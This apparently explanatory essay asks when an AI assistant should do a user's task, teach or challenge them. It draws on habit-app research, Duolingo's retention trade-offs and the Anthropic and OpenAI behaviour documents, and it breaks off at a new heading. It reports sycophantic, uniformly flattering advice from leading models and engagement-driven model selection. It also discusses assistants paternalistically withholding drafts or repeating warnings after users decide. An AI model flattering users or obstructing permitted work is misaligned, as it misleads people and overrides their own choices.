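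In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked AI answers above the most popular Reddit answers for effectiveness and warmth. But they judged only the text, and even good advice may not change much for the person who receives it.

A longer relationship doesn't clearly help either. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that a month of conversations with AI designed to seek a relationship with the user had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, 992 people discussed relationships with an AI every day for five days. Some versions remembered earlier conversations or had the person's answers to a survey. How close people felt to the AI, and how competent they thought it was, depended more on repeated use than on this personalisation.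 Talking to the AI also affected how willing people said they were to seek advice from other people, which a company would miss if it looked only at conversations with its own product.

### What entitles a coach to challenge someone

Assistants seldom challenge people unprompted. Myra Cheng, who led the *Science* experiments on sycophancy, says in HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) that AI advice by default does not give people "tough love". A company could easily train an assistant to be tougher, but its users may not have agreed to be challenged, as a coach's clients usually have.

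In that agreement, the coaching contract, the client says what they want to achieve, and client and coach settle what they will work on, how often they will meet and for how long. De Haan and Nilsson recommend careful contracting because they think it strengthens the trust that makes coaching work. An AI assistant's terms of service contain nothing like this contract. Users can get closer to one by saving standing instructions, which products such as ChatGPT allow, or by choosing a learning mode. The report-writer's remark in spring was at most an invitation to propose a contract.

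A coaching contract also limits which subjects the coach advises on. Someone who hires a coach to help with presentations has not asked for opinions on their marriage. Purpose-built AI coaches can have similar limits. *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue* (2026) describes one for university students, whose fixed instructions were to help with goals and everyday wellbeing but not to give diagnoses or crisis advice. A general-purpose assistant has no such boundary. A user may discuss a report and a divorce in the same conversation, and may want blunt feedback on the report without having agreed to it on the divorce.

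An assistant falls furthest short of a doctor or psychologist in its professional duties, though it doesn't always fall short of a coach in this way. Terblanche and colleagues point out that coaching is unregulated and that people can enter it with no training. Good coaches accept duties through their contracts or accrediting bodies, and clients can complain to those bodies. Assistants fall short on confidentiality in particular. Find Psychologist's *Should You Ask an AI Chatbot for Personal Advice?* warns that companies may store people's conversations, review them or use them to improve the system. Someone may tell a coach why they dread writing, but not tell an assistant if their employer pays for it and might be able to read the conversations.

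The right to leave is the protection that assistants come closest to providing. Users can close a chat in a second, without explaining themselves to a disappointed coach. The right is weaker on companion apps that make people feel guilty for saying goodbye, and for employees who have to use the assistant their company bought. Coaching also normally ends without the client having to quit. The trials averaged seven sessions, after which clients had to manage without their coach. An assistant has no last session unless someone sets one, so the report-writer could keep receiving encouragement for years without finding out whether they still need it.

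## What habit apps change, and for how long

If practising became a habit, the report-writer would need much less encouragement. Habit apps aim for roughly this by helping people repeat an activity, such as running or studying French. They have been on the market longer than AI coaches, and researchers have tested their methods on far more people.

### How a habit forms

A habit is a learned link between a situation and an action. When someone repeats an action in the same setting many times, the setting starts to prompt the action, which then takes little thought. Psychologists call the setting the cue and the lack of thought automaticity.

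*How are habits formed* (Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues, 2009) followed 96 people, mostly postgraduate students. Each chose something healthy to do once a day at a fixed point in their routine, such as running for 15 minutes before dinner. For 84 days, they recorded whether they had done it and rated how automatic it felt, which gave a score from 0 to 42.

The researchers fitted each person's scores to the curve y = a − be^(−cx), where y is automaticity on day x, a is the level at which it flattens out, b is how far below that level the person starts, and c is how fast the gap closes. A hypothetical person with the study's median values (a = 35, b = 30 and c = 0.042) would start at 5 and reach about 26 after four weeks and 33 after 66 days. Their daily gain would fall from 1.2 points on the first day to 0.1 on the sixtieth.

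People took a median of 66 days to reach 95% of their plateau, and individual times ranged from 18 to 254 days. These figures come from only 39 of the 82 people who provided enough data. The curve did not fit the others well, often because they had repeated the action less consistently. The study also stopped at 84 days, so any longer time is a projection from the curve. Exercise took 91 days, compared with 59 for drinking and 65 for eating, but the groups were too small to draw firm conclusions from the difference.

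Missing a single day lowered automaticity by only 0.29 points on average, and it recovered once the person resumed. Lally and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of exercise, in which people who missed a whole week were less likely to continue.

A habit can become automatic without helping the user grow. A habit of sitting down to write at eight each morning could make someone more self-directed, if it lasts without the app. But it won't necessarily improve their writing, because improving takes attention, and they could repeat the same mistakes every morning.

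### The parts of a habit app

An app for practising writing could combine five common features:

| Feature | Example | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Goal setting | The user chooses to write one paragraph every weekday | Turns a vague wish into something the user can repeat |
| Reminder | A message arrives after breakfast | Prompts the action until the setting does so by itself |
| Streak | A counter shows how many days in a row the user has practised | Makes stopping feel like a loss |
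| Reward | The user earns points, badges or small payments | Gives the user something today for work that pays off months later |
| Commitment device | The user stakes $20 on finishing the week | Makes it harder for the user to back out later |

The features can work against each other. If someone writes only when their phone buzzes, the phone may become the cue, and they may stop writing once they delete the app.

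### A test on 61,293 gym members

Katherine Milkman and Angela Duckworth of the University of Pennsylvania led a large test of such features, reported in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021). A megastudy tests many interventions at once on the same population, which makes them easier to compare. This one tested 54 four-week programmes on 61,293 members of 24 Hour Fitness, an American gym chain. The programmes shared a template in which members planned their workouts, received text reminders, and earned points usually worth 22 cents a visit, according to Inverse's *Habit Forming*. The researchers used members' check-in cards to count visits.

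During the four weeks, 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%. The most successful gave members a bonus for returning after a missed workout. According to Penn Today, the bonus was worth 9 cents, and most programmes would cost about 75 cents per person a month to run. Impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would work best, so companies that rely on their designers' instincts may choose the wrong ones.

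Only 8% of the programmes, or about four, had a measurable effect after they ended. The researchers could easily have missed small effects in the others, because the programmes averaged about 1,100 members each. Taken together, the programmes that worked had some carry-over, in proportion to what earlier research had found.

Four weeks is also short compared with the time habits took to form in Lally and colleagues' study. Their typical participant would have reached about three quarters of their plateau by then, but by repeating a behaviour daily, and few people go to the gym every day. So the megastudy gives good reason to doubt that a cheap month-long programme will change people permanently, but it is weaker evidence about a programme lasting half a year. It also measured visits rather than fitness, so a member who checked in but didn't exercise would have counted as a success.

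### What a broken streak does

*On or Off Track* (Silverman and Barasch, 2022) reports seven studies of streaks, defined as doing something at least three times in a row. Silverman told the University of Delaware that the idea for the research came from someone who lost interest in an activity after forgetting to track it once.

INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating* describes a study by Silverman and Barasch in which participants did four strength exercises. The app then told some of them that it had not logged the last one. Everyone knew they had done all four, but 66% of those with an intact streak chose another strength exercise, compared with 58% of those with a broken one. Silverman and Barasch conclude that keeping the streak becomes a goal in itself, separate from getting fit or learning a language. A break discouraged people more when they blamed themselves for it,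 and less when they could repair the streak.

These experiments mostly used simulated apps and measured what people did next, so they don't show how many people give up an activity for good. Lally and colleagues found that missing one day does almost no harm to a habit, but an app that displays a broken streak can give people a reason to stop. The best gym programme instead rewarded people for coming back after a missed workout.

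Silverman and Barasch advise companies not to draw attention to broken streaks and to let users repair them. This should help users who want to continue, but companies can also use it to make money from them. Almost half of participants were willing to do something they disliked, such as watching an advertisement, to keep or repair a streak. In an article from the University of Colorado Boulder (2023), Barasch calls streaks a "win-win" because users do what they set out to do and their engagement "means money for the business". Streaks are a win-win only as long as keeping them still helps with the user's original goal.

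### Do rewards crowd out interest?

Deci's puzzle experiment suggested that payment can weaken people's interest in something they already enjoy. In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found a similar effect in nursery-school children who liked drawing. Children who drew to win a promised certificate later spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had received no certificate. A surprise certificate did not reduce drawing time. In 1999, Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan combined 128 experiments and found that expected tangible rewards for doing a task tended to reduce interest in it, while praise tended to increase it. Other psychologists disputed their analysis.

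But many people who need an app to get them to the gym have little interest in exercise for rewards to undermine. In a study published in 2009, Uri Gneezy and Gary Charness paid students to go to the gym repeatedly for a month, and the students continued to go more often after the payments stopped. The gain came mainly from students who had not been going regularly. Lally and colleagues' participants formed habits without any reward for repeating the action, though they had chosen actions they wanted to do. An app that gives points for writing could therefore do more harm to the motivation of someone who enjoys writing than to that of someone who dreads it, and most apps give both the same points.

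### Duolingo: coming back and learning

Duolingo, the language app, is the best-known product built on streaks, points and reminders. The evidence that people come back to it is strong, though nearly all of it comes from the company. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026), citing the company's filing, reports an average of 64.9 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, 29% more than a year earlier. Pulse 2.0's *Duolingo* reports a record 84% retention rate for the previous quarter. Management credited the faster user growth partly to a one-time "Streak Revival" campaign.

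Duolingo's *Form 8-K* (2025) defines a daily user as anyone who engages with the app on a given day. Someone who rushes through an exercise at 11:55 p.m. to save a streak counts as much as someone who studies for an hour.

The evidence that people learn is thinner, and Duolingo was involved in much of it. In a 2012 report that Duolingo paid for, Roumen Vesselinov and John Grego estimated that a beginner would need about 34 hours on the app to learn as much Spanish as in a first university semester. In 2021, Xiangying Jiang and colleagues, most of whom worked for Duolingo, tested 225 people who had finished its beginner material in Spanish or French. Their reading and listening scores were similar to those of university students after four semesters. That result is impressive, but the study left out everyone who gave up before finishing and didn't test speaking or writing.

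Independent researchers at Michigan State University followed nine people who used Duolingo to learn Turkish for 12 weeks. The learners improved, and those who spent longer on the app tended to improve more. However, none of these three studies randomly assigned some learners to the same lessons without streaks and points, so we can't tell from them whether the features that bring people back also help them learn.

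### How the company describes the trade-off

In November 2025, Duolingo's chief executive, Luis von Ahn, told shareholders that the company was trying to balance making money, adding users and teaching better. He wrote that selling more subscriptions pays off at once, adding users takes longer, and teaching better takes longest because it has to attract users before they can bring in money. He said Duolingo would now invest proportionally more in teaching, and would put user numbers ahead of revenue when deciding which tested changes to launch.

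Duolingo's *Form 8-K/A* (2026) sets out a February 2026 plan to "prioritize teaching better and user growth", where growth means more users. The company expected to give up more than $50 million in bookings (customer payments) by showing free users fewer advertisements and subscription offers. It also promised more speaking practice and more advanced lessons.

The plan's main numerical goal, though, was 100 million daily users in 2028. The highlights at the top of the letter list users, subscribers and money, but no measure of learning. Von Ahn did set a teaching target of extending the nine most popular courses to the level needed for an office job in the language. But this target covers what Duolingo publishes, and the company could reach it even if no learner got that far.

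Investors disliked the plan's cost, and Duolingo's shares fell 14% after the first-quarter results. The Next Web's *Duolingo beat every estimate Wall Street had* (2026) argued that rivals with AI could copy the lessons more easily than the daily habit. By August, *Duolingo's soft quarterly revenue outlook overshadows stronger user growth forecast* (Sriram, 2026) described the strategy simply as prioritising engagement.

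In November 2026, von Ahn said that Duolingo was running hundreds of A/B tests a week, in which random groups of users get different versions of the app. He said the tests had mainly improved retention (Sanders, 2026, *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). Duolingo was starting to focus more on making money again, though von Ahn promised not to add friction for free users. The company had also set aside $11.4 million for a company-wide bonus that depended on reaching a target for daily users.

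Some of the year's changes probably helped people learn. Duolingo moved Video Call, which lets learners practise conversation with an AI character, to a cheaper subscription with about ten times as many users. A company that cares about teaching also has good reason to care about retention, because learners who leave the app stop learning from it.

### How a sincere company can drift

A company that uses retention to choose between lessons can still choose the wrong one. Suppose Duolingo tests two versions of a course on 100 learners each. The harder version keeps 60 of them for a month, and each learns 50 words. The easier one keeps 80, who learn 30 words each. The harder version has taught 3,000 words and the easier one 2,400, but the easier one has higher retention. If those 80 learners had learned 40 words each, or 3,200 in total, the easier version would have been the better choice,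 and the retention figures would have been the same.

A company that runs hundreds of such tests a week can shift a long way toward retention without anyone deciding to care less about learning. A difference in retention shows up within days or weeks, while a difference in fluency may take months. Staff whose bonuses depend on daily users have another reason to act on the quicker result.

An AI assistant with a coach mode could develop the same way. Its makers might start out wanting people to write better, but track practice sessions because those are easy to count. After a year of tests, the assistant might be very good at getting people to start a session, perhaps by making the exercises shorter and praising every attempt. The report-writer would have a 300-day streak but might write no better than before. OpenAI made a comparable choice when it released the version of GPT-4o that test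 users came back to more often.

### People who choose limits

An assistant can avoid this drift without leaving people alone, because many want something to hold them to their plans. Most participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment used the tool that limited their time on social media. Some people accept much stricter limits. In a 2006 study, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered customers of a Philippine bank an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but 28% of those customers opened one.

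In a 2010 study, Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered Philippine smokers a harsher arrangement. Smokers paid money into an account for six months and lost it to charity if they then failed a nicotine test. Only 11% signed up. Even so, smokers who were offered the account, including those who declined it, were 3 percentage points more likely than a control group to pass the test, and the difference remained in a surprise test at 12 months. Few of the gym programmes had any measurable effect once they ended.

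Signing up for a limit does not prove that it is good for the person. Anett John found that 55% of people who chose one savings commitment in the Philippines failed to keep it and paid the penalty. In another experiment, Mariana Carrera and colleagues found that many gym members would accept a contract that paid them only if they went often, but many would also accept one that paid only if they went rarely. Some had probably misunderstood the offer or just felt like saying yes.

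A streak differs from these commitments, although people also put up with unpleasant things to keep one. The smokers chose what to give up and knew when the contract would end, whereas an app usually starts the streak itself and never ends it. The report-writer could ask an assistant to withhold drafts of routine reports for a fixed ten weeks, with no streak counter. That would leave time for a habit to form, but they would then have less reason to open the app, so a company that pays bonuses based on daily user numbers is unlikely to suggest it.

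## Specifying when an assistant should do the task, teach or challenge

Before a company could let users bar its assistant from writing drafts for ten weeks, it would have to decide what the assistant should do when one of them asks for a draft in week three. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their assistants should treat users, including when a request may conflict with what the user wants in the longer run. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described, so the documents are better evidence of what the companies intend than of what users will get.

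### Claude's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. It mostly gives Claude considerations to weigh, with few fixed rules, partly because a narrow rule can change a model's character in unintended ways. If Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might learn to care more about protecting itself than about meeting people's needs. A rule to add a lesson to every answer could go wrong in a similar way.

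To be helpful, Claude should pay attention to five things:

| What Claude should consider | What it means | In the report-writer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate desires | The result the person wants now, read neither too literally nor too liberally | A report they can send within the hour |
| Final goals | The motive behind the request | A boss who can make a decision after reading it |
| Background desiderata | Unstated standards that the answer should meet | The firm's usual format and the writer's own tone |
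| Autonomy | The person's right to decide matters within their own life | If they want a long background section, Claude can object but should write it |
| Wellbeing | The person's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests | The stress of the deadline, and perhaps the spring goal |

The spring goal of writing better is hard to place in this table because it isn't the motive for requesting this report. Askell and colleagues address it more directly in a passage on reliance, where they write that acceptable forms of reliance are those a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. They add that this changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in the person's interest.

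So the spring remark matters, but the passage doesn't say whether it outweighs a deadline. The test's result also depends on how much reliance it covers. The report-writer might endorse getting today's draft, and each of the forty before it, but be dismayed to have relied on the assistant for all of them.

Claude can avoid imposing its own idea of a good life by drawing on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a positive presence in someone's life. According to the constitution, people often see flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive, and moralising and paternalism as disrespectful. They generally see honesty and support for a person's growth as signs of real care. Most people would probably agree, and Anthropic can say this without choosing between theories of flourishing. But a remark about practising more could be support or moralising, depending on when the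 assistant makes it and how often it has made it before. People also disagree about how blunt a good friend should be.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The new version has five main values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is close to both growth and autonomy.

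OpenAI's Model Spec, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns against models that follow instructions literally or seek immediate approval, because they fail people in situations those people hadn't anticipated. It also warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. GPT, as the document now calls the model, should consider how a user might respond if given missing information or a chance to think. If someone may regret sending an angry email, GPT can say so, but it should not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision they have already made.

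Harsanyi's theory left someone to guess a person's informed preferences. OpenAI lets GPT make that guess but not act on it without asking.

The Model Spec also opposes sycophancy. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. In March, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) listed avoiding sycophancy as a default, which users and developers can change, rather than a hard rule. GPT can adapt its tone to the context without being asked, but it should change how truthful and objective it is only on explicit instruction. A user could ask for a pep talk before a presentation, but GPT shouldn't start praising weak reports just because the user seems to enjoy it.

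In the same article, OpenAI said the Model Spec commits it to optimising answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. That would help guard against the drift that can affect habit apps. But a commitment about optimising answers might not stop OpenAI from choosing between finished models by how often users return, as it did with GPT-4o.

### Where the two documents differ

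Under both documents, an assistant that disagrees with a competent adult about their own affairs should usually say so and then let them decide. The documents differ more on how far the assistant should itself care about people's good. Anthropic wants Claude's helpfulness to come from care for users' overall flourishing. OpenAI said in March that benefiting humanity was the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the October revision may have widened the gap. In that revision, OpenAI removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI described this as retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that telling a model to love humanity is not guidance about style.

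Suppose a user who has never mentioned learning asks for a forty-first draft. Claude could infer that relying on it so much is bad for them and gently raise the concern. GPT could also mention a consequence the user may have overlooked, so the two answers might look the same. The assistants are more likely to differ in how often they bring up the subject unasked over a year.

Anthropic's approach should adapt better to unusual people, but Askell and colleagues accept that relying on judgement makes Claude less predictable and harder to evaluate. Testers can easily count how many times an assistant mentioned practice after a user said no, but deciding whether it showed good judgement is much harder. Specific rules help less if their examples are too easy. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult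 cases. Few people would object to a warning about an angry email, so developers would learn much more from an example about the forty-first draft.

### Three roles for the user to choose from

Letting users say what kind of help they want would also reduce the guesswork. *Position*, by Ashton Anderson, Harsh Kumar and two colleagues, proposes that every provider offer at least one opt-in mode designed for long-term wellbeing. Users would choose between a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks it through with them, and a coach that challenges them. The coach would briefly explain any pushback by citing evidence or a goal the user had stated. Users could overrule the coach, change the goal or switch roles at any time.

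The coach would also respond to patterns across conversations. If someone kept asking for reassurance about the same relationship, it could point this out and ask whether they wanted a different kind of help. It would nudge the person first, then challenge them, and suggest outside support only when more was at stake.

The proposal is mainly for life guidance, such as relationships, habits and hard decisions. Anderson and colleagues think immediate preference remains a reasonable target for coding, summarising and many other productivity tasks. The report-writer's case fits both categories, because today's request is a productivity task but wanting to write better is a self-improvement goal. An assistant that sorted requests by type might never connect the request to that goal.

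Anderson and colleagues answer four opposing views. According to one, training on preferences should remain the default because most people like the result, and an assistant concerned with their long-term good would seem intrusive. They reply that they want to add a mode, not replace the default. This meets the objection, but people who never change the default would keep the assistant that the paper criticises.

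Critics also say that long-term outcomes are too hard to measure and that trying would invade people's privacy. The paper argues that measurement should be voluntary and collect as little data as possible, and that companies already optimise for engagement, which also affects people's lives in the long run. The point about engagement is a fair criticism of current practice, but it doesn't show that better measures will work.

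A third worry is that any wellbeing mode imposes contested values. To address this, Anderson and colleagues rely on choice, stated reasons and the right to overrule the assistant. They admit that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people, and want auditors to examine these too.

The last opposing view is that companies could build the roles into the product without changing how they train models, for instance by adding written instructions when the user selects "coach". Anderson and colleagues argue that such instructions would keep conflicting with the model's training to seek approval. Experience with AI tutors supports this argument, since written instructions did not reliably stop models from giving answers to students who pressed for them.

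### Whether a model can stay in role

Choosing a coach is only useful if the model then behaves like one. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, studied whether models vary their approach to suit the situation. They took 1,280 requests for advice from Reddit and compared human replies with those of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, three leading models from late 2025. Another AI model then sorted the replies into five types:

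- A Healer comforts people and helps them make their own decisions.
- A Stoic challenges people and helps them face the facts.
- A Technician gives neutral, practical instructions.
- An Enabler comforts people in a way that lets them avoid the facts or the decision.
- A Doomer is harsh and offers no way forward.

Between 91.3% and 99.8% of the models' replies were of the Healer type, compared with 46.2% of human replies. Using a different AI model to sort the replies changed the size of the gap, but the leading models' replies were always less varied than people's.

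Kumar and colleagues then tried to correct this in Olmo-3-7B, a small open model. Training it to imitate the human replies made its replies more varied but worse. Where the human had challenged someone constructively, 57% to 68% of the imitations were of the Doomer type. When 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked the replies, they placed each imitating model above the original only about a quarter of the time, even when judging which reply would help more in the longer term. Simply training an assistant to disagree more might therefore make it ruder without making it a better coach.

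A two-stage method worked better. The researchers first trained the model on AI-written advice, selected because its approach was close to that of a human reply, and then trained it further by rewarding good advice. A second group of 159 raters expected this version to help people more in the longer term than the original. They liked the two versions about equally in the moment, but saw more potential for harm in the new one. The raters were making predictions about other people's problems, and nobody checked whether the advice helped.

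The study doesn't directly test Anderson and colleagues' proposal, because its five types don't match the roles of concierge, collaborator and coach. But it suggests that a button labelled "coach" might change less than users expect. Given six attempts at each situation that called for a challenge, the original Olmo model produced a constructive challenge only 7.9% of the time. Guidance based on the human reply raised the rate to 21.7–23.1% in a smaller set of situations. Larger models may follow such guidance better.

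### What makes the relationship appropriate

People broadly know what to expect from a secretary, a coach or a friend, but a general-purpose assistant may act as all three in one afternoon. In *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), Arianna Manzini and colleagues ask what makes a relationship between a user and an assistant appropriate. They draw on values that matter in human relationships: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. They warn against relationships that harm users directly, limit their personal development or exploit their emotional dependence. They also warn against letting people rely on an assistant in practical ways when its makers are not adequately committed to their needs.

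The concern about personal development gives an assistant a reason to offer teaching. The concern about emotional dependence limits how it may teach, because a coach mode could get people to practise by making them afraid of disappointing it. The concern about practical reliance applies even if each draft was the right answer to the request, so an assistant that considers only one request at a time will miss it. Someone who has had an assistant write all their reports for a year will be in trouble if the company withdraws it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

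### A decision procedure

These rules and proposals could be combined into six questions for an assistant to consider before it answers:

1. **Who set the goal?** A growth goal counts if the user stated it, or if someone with authority over their learning did, such as a teacher. If the assistant only inferred it, it may mention the goal once. If there is no such goal, it does the task.
2. **Does the skill matter to the goal?** Drafting an argument is practice for someone who wants to write better, but converting the report to PDF is not. If the task doesn't exercise the skill, the assistant does it.
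3. **Is it urgent?** If teaching could make the user miss a deadline, the assistant does the task now and offers to teach later.
4. **What is at stake?** If giving the user exactly what they asked for could do serious harm, the assistant says so, whether or not they have a growth goal.
5. **Can the user undo it?** If not, the assistant checks before acting. If so, it can usually go ahead.
6. **Should it ask?** It asks only if the answer could change what it does and is worth the interruption.

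The first three questions determine whether the assistant should do the task or teach, while stakes and reversibility determine whether it should challenge the user. A rough calculation can help the assistant decide whether to ask the user a question first. Suppose it is about to give the help it thinks the user probably wants. Let p be the chance that it is wrong about this, L the time the user loses if it is wrong, and c the time the user needs to answer a question. The question is worth asking if pL is greater than c.

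To take invented numbers, if it is Monday and the report is due on Friday, p might be 0.4, L ten minutes and c half a minute. Then pL is four minutes, which is more than c, so the assistant should ask whether the user wants a draft or help writing their own. With an hour left, p might be only 0.02. Then pL is 12 seconds, which is less than c, so the assistant should write the report without asking. The value of c should also include the user's annoyance, which will grow if the assistant asks every Monday, so the assistant could offer to remember the answer.

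The table shows how the procedure applies to the urgent report and two other requests. One user wants a script to rename 3,000 holiday photos. Another has chosen coach mode to get better at handling conflict, and now tells the assistant to send an angry email to their whole department.

| Question | Urgent report | Photo script | Angry email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The user, in spring | Nobody | The user, when choosing coach mode |
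| Does the skill matter to it? | Yes | There is no goal | Yes |
| Is it urgent? | Yes | No | No |
| What is at stake? | The user's standing at work | The order of the photos | Working relationships, perhaps the job |
| Can the user undo it? | Yes, until they send it | Only if the script records the old names | No |
| Should the assistant ask? | No | No | Yes, before sending |
| What it does | Writes the report and offers to go through it tomorrow | Writes a script that also saves the old names | Gives a reason to wait and offers to save a draft, but sends the email if the user confirms |

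For the email, the assistant should give a reason that refers to the goal the user set. It might point out that the user wanted to stop replying to colleagues while angry. It should do this only once, because repeating the warning after the user has confirmed would obstruct them instead of challenging them.

The assistant can add a short explanation even for a contented user who has no growth goal, and the user can ignore it. This is a reply to perfectionists, who could object that the procedure never teaches such a user.

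### Defaults and people who never opt in

Even if a company makes coach mode optional, it still steers people, because it has to choose the default. Under this procedure, the assistant does the task by default, and a year of having it write drafts may change what someone wants.

To measure how much the default matters, the company could randomly assign users to start with drafts or coaching. Suppose 15% of those who start with drafts switch to coaching, and 25% of those who start with coaching switch to drafts. Then about 60% of users would probably have kept whichever mode they were given, so their use of it is weak evidence of what they want. The company could ask those users which they prefer the first time they make a suitable request, and let them skip the question.

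The people who would gain most from a coach may also be the least likely to choose one. Someone who overestimates how much they learn from finished drafts has no obvious reason to switch to a coach. Few people tend to take up demanding tools, as happened with the contract offered to smokers in the Philippines.

But that doesn't mean a company should enrol the others in coach mode without asking, since they may have better uses for their time. The company could help people make a more informed choice, for example by telling them what coach mode has achieved for users like them, if it has tested this. It can also improve the ordinary assistant, since nobody should have to choose a special mode to get honest feedback on a report.

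### Goals that go out of date

An assistant with a long memory could hold people to goals they have dropped. The October Model Spec has new rules on context that should help prevent this. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article on the revision, the model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. It should also distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. A preference inferred from context must never override an explicit instruction from the same person or from someone with more authority.

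These rules stop GPT from using the report-writer's past conversations to override what they ask for now. It can't refuse to write today's draft because it has concluded from old conversations that they would rather practise. It also can't write all of next week's report because they have asked for forty drafts before, if they say they want to write this one themselves.

The rule about inferred preferences doesn't settle a conflict between two explicit instructions, such as a ban on drafts this month and a request for one today. Users still need to choose in advance how they can cancel a ban. The assistant could also save each goal with the date it was set, what it covers and when it ends. A goal without an end date could expire after three months unless the user renews it. Some people would lose a goal they still wanted, but they could easily set it again.

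An assistant that remembers a user's goals can also reveal them to the wrong people. Cornelißen describes an example from the Model Spec in which a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. Similarly, a covering note to the report-writer's boss shouldn't mention that the writer is trying to improve their writing.

### When an operator wants something else

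Many people use an assistant inside a product built by another business, which Anthropic calls an operator and OpenAI calls a developer. Both companies generally give that business's instructions priority over the user's. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* ranks OpenAI first, then developers, then users, and Mowshowitz finds this order essentially unchanged in the October version.

A consulting firm might tell its assistant to produce only finished drafts. If a trainee asks for help learning to write them, the firm's instruction conflicts with the trainee's growth. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to follow even unexplained restrictions if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. Their example is an airline that doesn't want its assistant to discuss the weather, perhaps because customers might take its remarks as a forecast of delays. The consulting firm's instruction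 would probably pass this test, because saving time is an ordinary business reason.

The test is whether each instruction makes sense for the business, so it can miss a slow loss of skill across a whole profession. In the airline example, though, the employee tells the customer that they can't discuss the subject. If Claude is equally open with the trainee, the trainee at least knows to practise elsewhere.

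The constitution says that users are entitled to some things that operators cannot override, and that Claude should give operators less benefit of the doubt the more harmful their instructions could be. For example, a companion app's operator who told Claude to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye would be asking for the kind of manipulation that the constitution calls corrosive.

Some operators will want the assistant to encourage growth more than their users do. A school may forbid it to give finished answers, which is reasonable because pupils are there to learn. An employer might also want staff to draft their own reports before the assistant comments on them. Employers can decide how their staff work, but Askell and colleagues note that users may not be able to see an operator's instructions. The assistant should therefore say that it has instructions not to write drafts. Otherwise,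 employees may think it is bad at writing reports and not know that they could raise the policy with their employer.

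## Training an assistant on outcomes that come later

Rules about when to teach don't help much if the assistant teaches badly, so a company also has to train it to teach well. Approval training suits this poorly because a rater scores a reply within minutes, while the report-writer's ability improves weeks later, probably in a document the company never sees. Even if the company saw the improvement, it couldn't easily tell which reply had helped. The writer may have improved because of a hint the assistant gave in March, a blunt comment from their boss, or simply the experience of reading forty reports.

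Engineers call this the credit-assignment problem. Averaging over users helps, but it takes many of them. Suppose half of users would succeed at a later task on their own, and one earlier hint raises that to 55%. To detect the difference reliably, a company would have to give the hint to about 1,600 randomly chosen users, withhold it from another 1,600, and test everyone without the assistant. It could do this for a few general styles of help, but not for every reply. *Position* argues that as outcomes get further away, training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful, which for most products means approval and engagement.

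### A toy objective

Suppose, for illustration, that a finished answer is worth 1.0 to a user now. A hint is worth 0.7 now, because it takes longer and the result may be worse, but it adds 0.05 to the user's chance of succeeding unaided at each of n later tasks. If success on a later task counts w times as much as success today, the hint is worth 0.7 + 0.05wn in total, which is more than the finished answer when wn is greater than 6.

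With equal weights (w = 1), the two options tie at six later tasks, and the hint wins from the seventh.

| Situation | w | n | Value of a hint | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weekly report, for a year | 1 | 50 | 3.2 | Hint |
| A wedding speech, perhaps with one more to come | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | Finished answer |
| A weekly report, with later ability counted at a tenth | 0.1 | 50 | 0.95 | Finished answer |

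The company can estimate n from how often someone makes similar requests. It can't estimate w this way, because w expresses how much later ability matters, and the three accounts disagree about that. If the user will always have an assistant available, they may never attempt the later tasks alone. Someone who cares only about satisfying preferences could then set w close to zero, while a perfectionist would keep it high. The figure of 0.05 matters just as much, because if a hint actually adds only 0.02, the user needs more than 15 later tasks to benefit.

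The formula also goes wrong if a developer applies it to one reply at a time. When the report-writer has an hour left before a deadline, a hint might be worth only 0.2 to them today, but with 50 reports to come it would still total 2.7, so the assistant would give the hint and let them miss the deadline. If it wrote today's report and gave the hint next week, they would lose only one week of the later benefit. A developer therefore has to score sequences of replies, which makes it even harder to assign credit.

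### Signals from cheap to costly

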